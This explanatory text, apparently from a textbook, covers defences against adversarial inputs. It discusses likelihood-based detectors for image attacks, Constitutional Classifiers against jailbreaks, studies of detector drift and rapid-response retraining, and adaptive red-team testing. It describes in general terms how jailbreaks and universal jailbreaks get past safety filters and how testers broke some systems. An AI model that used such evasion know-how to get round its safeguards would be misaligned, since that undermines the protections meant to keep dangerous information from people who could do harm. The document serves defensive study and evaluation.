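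An attack program typically alters a picture of a cat slightly until the classifier labels it a dog. If the model of dogs is good, the altered picture should still be a very improbable dog. Li and colleagues use this idea, and a related one about confidence, to reject a picture in any of these cases:

- The picture is improbable whatever its label, so −log p(x) is above a threshold.
- The picture is improbable for the label y that the classifier picked, so −log p(x, y) is above a threshold for that label.
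- The classifier's probabilities for the various labels are too far from the average for training pictures of the class it picked, for example because it is unusually unsure.

Each threshold is the average over the training pictures plus a multiple of the standard deviation. In a made-up example, −log p(x, dog) averages 500 for training pictures of dogs, with a standard deviation of 20, and the multiple is 2. The threshold is 540, so the detector rejects an altered picture of a cat that scores 580.

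Li and colleagues set their thresholds so that the detector rejected 5% of unaltered training pictures. On handwritten digits, and on small photographs of airplanes and frogs, their classifiers resisted standard attack programs better than ordinary networks did, and the rejection rules caught many of the attacks that got past the classifier. The attack programs in the main tests had full access to the classifier but no information about the detector. Li and colleagues used only two classes of photograph partly because their fully generative classifiers labelled fewer than half of the pictures correctly when tested on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. A generative model with a much deeper network reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for an adversarially trained network described in the last section. Combining the method with features from an ordinary network worked better on the ten-class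 task.

The reasoning behind the rules also assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that generative models give some outliers a high probability. They suggest also rejecting inputs whose probability is suspiciously high, but leave this for later work.

### Unusual but innocent

In most applications, legitimate inputs far outnumber malicious ones, so even a 5% false alarm rate can mean that most rejected inputs are legitimate. Suppose one card payment in a thousand is fraudulent. Among a million payments, 1,000 are fraudulent and 999,000 are genuine, and a detector with that false alarm rate rejects 49,950 of the genuine ones. Even if it catches every fraud, 98% of the payments it rejects are genuine.

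These errors affect customers who do something unusual but legal, such as buying a first car or paying for a hotel in a country they have never visited. An anomaly detector measures only how unusual an input is, so it can't distinguish these customers from thieves.

A designer can reduce the harm from false alarms by sending unfamiliar inputs to a second, more careful check instead of refusing them. A bank, for example, might text the customer. Flagging 5% of legitimate inputs is then acceptable if the second check clears nearly all of them.

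### Generating attacks to train on

Another response is to train the classifier on more attacks, so that fewer are unfamiliar to it. Adversarial training does this for small changes to pictures. For attacks written in ordinary language, designers can now have a language model write thousands of examples.

Companies train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with chemical weapons. A jailbreak is a way of writing a request that gets the model to answer anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to block jailbreaks of its Claude models. The paper focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work for nearly all questions in a subject. A non-expert trying to make a weapon would need correct and detailed answers to many questions, and couldn't easily tell which answers were wrong.

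The designers start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. They then produce training data in several steps:

1. A language model without training in refusal writes requests and answers for every category, harmless ones included.
2. Programs multiply these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and applying known jailbreak methods.
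3. A language model reads descriptions of known methods and writes new attacks.
4. The designers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text and train the classifiers on all of it.

One classifier checks each request. Another checks the answer while the model is writing it, estimating after each word or part of a word how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. It stops the answer if the estimate goes above a threshold. It can't take back what the user has already read, and a single estimate that is too high can cut off a harmless answer.

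The 2014 method of Biggio and colleagues also trains on simulated attacks. The main difference is that the designer of a constitution has to predict what attackers want, and the programs then generate many ways of asking for it. Goals are probably easier to predict than methods. An attacker can word a request in endless ways, but a useful answer has to contain the dangerous information, much as a malicious PDF has to keep its conserved features.

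### What human testers found in 2025

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype built to be as strict as possible. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them took an active part, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours, though the true figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400.

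The testers submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained answers to more than five, and the best tester reached six by combining several reports.

To illustrate what this means for an attacker, they took the best tester's record as a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to any one question. If a project has ten steps and each needs such an answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that success on one question is independent of success on the others. A universal jailbreak would violate that assumption, so the calculation applies only as long as nobody finds one.

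The prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more lenient system from smaller models, with a longer list of permitted content and more varied training examples, and tested a version designed to block chemical weapons content. The guarded model blocked over 95% of attacks produced with methods held back from training, compared with 14% for the same model without the classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for harmless questions about chemistry.

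The classifiers generally improved with more training data and more ways of varying it, which supports the idea of widening the range of attacks. But hundreds of people tried to beat only the version that refused nearly half of all traffic, and no human testers targeted the lenient one. The 95% figure comes from generated attacks, and the researchers assembled all of them, although some were new to the classifiers.

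### The 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that further testing exposed weaknesses in the 2025 design. They replaced the separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that judges each answer together with the request. This worked better but needed more computation, so they split the work into two stages, similar to the bank's second check.

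The first stage of the final system is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. The probe takes almost no extra compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For that traffic, the system bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

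The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, even though they were trained on the same kind of data. In a test on recorded attacks, combining them worked substantially better than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this comparison using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

People were paid to attack four systems and try to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack is a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's answer.

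| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system clearly uses much less compute than the older design. It refuses 0.05% of requests, some of which are presumably harmful. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement didn't come from the new design.

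The evidence that the final system is harder to beat than the 2025 design is weaker than it looks in the table, because the counts are small. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with the three to four they would have found at the older design's rate. If the two systems were equally strong and the attempts independent, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time.

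No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. The paid testers had also found none for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and considerable effort.

A broader problem is that the constitution lists only the kinds of misuse its designers thought of. A classifier trained to recognise questions about chemical weapons can't be expected to stop a kind of misuse that isn't on the list. The designers can add a category and generate examples of it much faster than they could collect real ones, but only after somebody has thought of it.

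### How quickly a detector goes out of date

If some new attacks will always get through, a designer can at least try to make each of them work only briefly.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly a jailbreak detector becomes outdated. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

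Labelling everything by hand each week to keep the detector up to date is too expensive, so Piet and colleagues used the detector to label each week's requests, then trained the next version on those labels. With false alarms held at 0.1%, the miss rate over the whole period fell from about 4% to 0.3%, as low as with retraining on human labels.

Training the detector on its own labels worked because jailbreaks changed slowly. Each version could still recognise the following week's slightly altered jailbreaks, and training on those prepared the detector for the next alteration. The method fails when a completely new kind of attack appears, because the detector labels it harmless and the next version learns from the wrong label.

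Self-training also needs enough human-labelled data at the start. When people labelled only the first week of data instead of the first month, the self-trained detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, while a detector retrained on human labels caught 99.8%. When the self-trained detector was also retrained monthly instead of weekly, it caught 95.6%, about the same as a detector that was never retrained.

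To catch new kinds of attack, Piet and colleagues added a monitor that tests what a suspicious request does instead of what it resembles. If a model's answer seems harmful, a program keeps the request's wording but replaces the question in it with each of ten other forbidden questions, all about different kinds of harm. If a small test model then gives answers covering at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the self-trained detector. But it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the detector missed, so it could flag them for human analysts.

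For these results, Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. They also had to simulate part of the timeline by drawing jailbreaks from a public website in proportion to users' votes. A detector that trains on its own labels would also be an obvious target for gradual poisoning.

### Repairing from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how much a defender can learn from the first few examples of a new attack. For each of six jailbreak strategies, they gave the defender as few as one successful example. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations that applied the strategy to different harmful requests, and the defender used them to retrain a classifier that checks incoming requests.

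After the defender had seen one example of each attack strategy, attacks of the same kind succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Peng and colleagues also tested variants of each strategy that the defender hadn't seen, and those succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Most of the benefit came from training on generated variations of the examples. Averaged over the familiar and unfamiliar kinds, about 12% of attacks succeeded when the defender trained only on the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it trained with 1,000 variations per strategy.

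Another of their defences used a language model to write text patterns that match the known attacks. It learned the familiar strategies almost as quickly but did considerably worse on the variants.

A repair can begin only after somebody notices the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the defender can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, by reviewing the model's answers. They also point out that the approach suits cases where each failure does little harm. The damage before a repair is roughly

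successful attacks per day × days until the repair works × harm per success

If a new kind of spam gets 1,000 messages a day past a filter and the repair takes three days, users only have to delete 3,000 messages. But if a single answer could help somebody cause mass deaths, even a repair within the hour might come too late. Peng and colleagues add that attackers who know how the repair works may be able to design attacks that exploit it, and that nobody had yet studied this properly.

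### Keeping the old protection

Retraining on a new attack can weaken the protection against earlier ones, as it did in the repeated spam game. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries*, Dai and colleagues study the same problem with image classifiers. Their method, continual robust training, first trains a network against the known attacks for 100 passes through the data, then trains it on each new attack for 10 passes.

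They define success with two limits on the network's loss under the worst known attack. The looser limit applies for a set period after the defender learns of a new attack. After that, the loss must fall back below the stricter limit for both the old attacks and the new one.

When Dai and colleagues trained networks only on the newest attack, the networks lost some of their resistance to earlier ones. The researchers reduced this drop by penalising how far an attack can move the network's outputs, both in the initial training and in the updates. Over a sequence of attacks that included L2 noise, warping and altered colours, the penalty raised accuracy under the worst attack by about 5.5 percentage points.

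This gain is modest and comes only from pictures. The definition of success also covers only the time after the defender discovers the attack. A network could meet both limits after failing for months before the discovery, and most of the damage from an attack nobody predicted may happen in those months.

### Testing with attackers who know the defence

Li and colleagues mainly used attack programs that weren't designed to evade their detector, Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers wouldn't react to theirs, and Peng and colleagues fixed the attack variants in advance. None of these tests shows what happens when somebody studies the defence and tries to beat it. In general, defences that do well against a fixed collection of attacks have done much worse against attackers who know how the defences work and adapt to them. Peng and colleagues write that people publicly broke many earlier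 defences for language models within hours of their release.

A useful test gives the testers at least as much help as a real attacker could get. Sharma and colleagues told their testers how the system was built. After the first submission, they usually told the testers which answers had met the standard and let them try again. A real attacker without expertise would struggle to judge the answers. However, the testers qualified for payment once their answers had half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, so they had no financial reason to look for better ones.

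A classifier may still be vulnerable even if no tester finds a universal jailbreak. Suppose that each of the 183 active testers had the same independent chance p of finding one. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)¹⁸³, which is 5% when p is about 1.6%. The result is therefore compatible with any p up to about 1.6%. At 1.6%, about 16 out of a thousand equally skilled and persistent attackers would succeed. One success may be enough, because people can share a universal jailbreak.

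The calculation also assumes that attackers are no better than the testers. The outside experts who broke the two-stage system in 2026 evidently were better, or had better tools. A test result depends as much on the testers as on the filter, so designers who report only that "nobody succeeded" leave out what readers need to know about the testers to interpret the result.

Testers can also find problems outside the classifier, which a simulated attack on the classifier alone would miss. One report to Sharma and colleagues seemed to contain answers to all ten questions. They found that the classifier had worked correctly and traced the result to an error in the software around it.

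### Holding back a model until its filters are ready

A company that doubts its classifier can also delay releasing the model it protects. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which he said were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

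The paused releases are more relevant here than the separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes that delay as mainly a way to gain time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. In January, Cunningham and colleagues had called their classifiers practical and effective for use in products. The November announcement doesn't contradict them, because how effective a classifier must be depends on how capable the model behind it is. A miss rate that is tolerable when a jailbroken model gives mediocre advice may be far too high when it gives expert advice.

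Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop. Evaluators with this access can learn much more about a system than a member of the public could, so they are better placed to run adaptive tests.

Withholding a model prevents attackers from probing it and gives the company time to fix the weaknesses its testers find, but it also keeps legitimate users out. It can't reveal the attacks that only real users would think of, and the methods of Piet and Peng and their colleagues can't repair anything without examples of those attacks.
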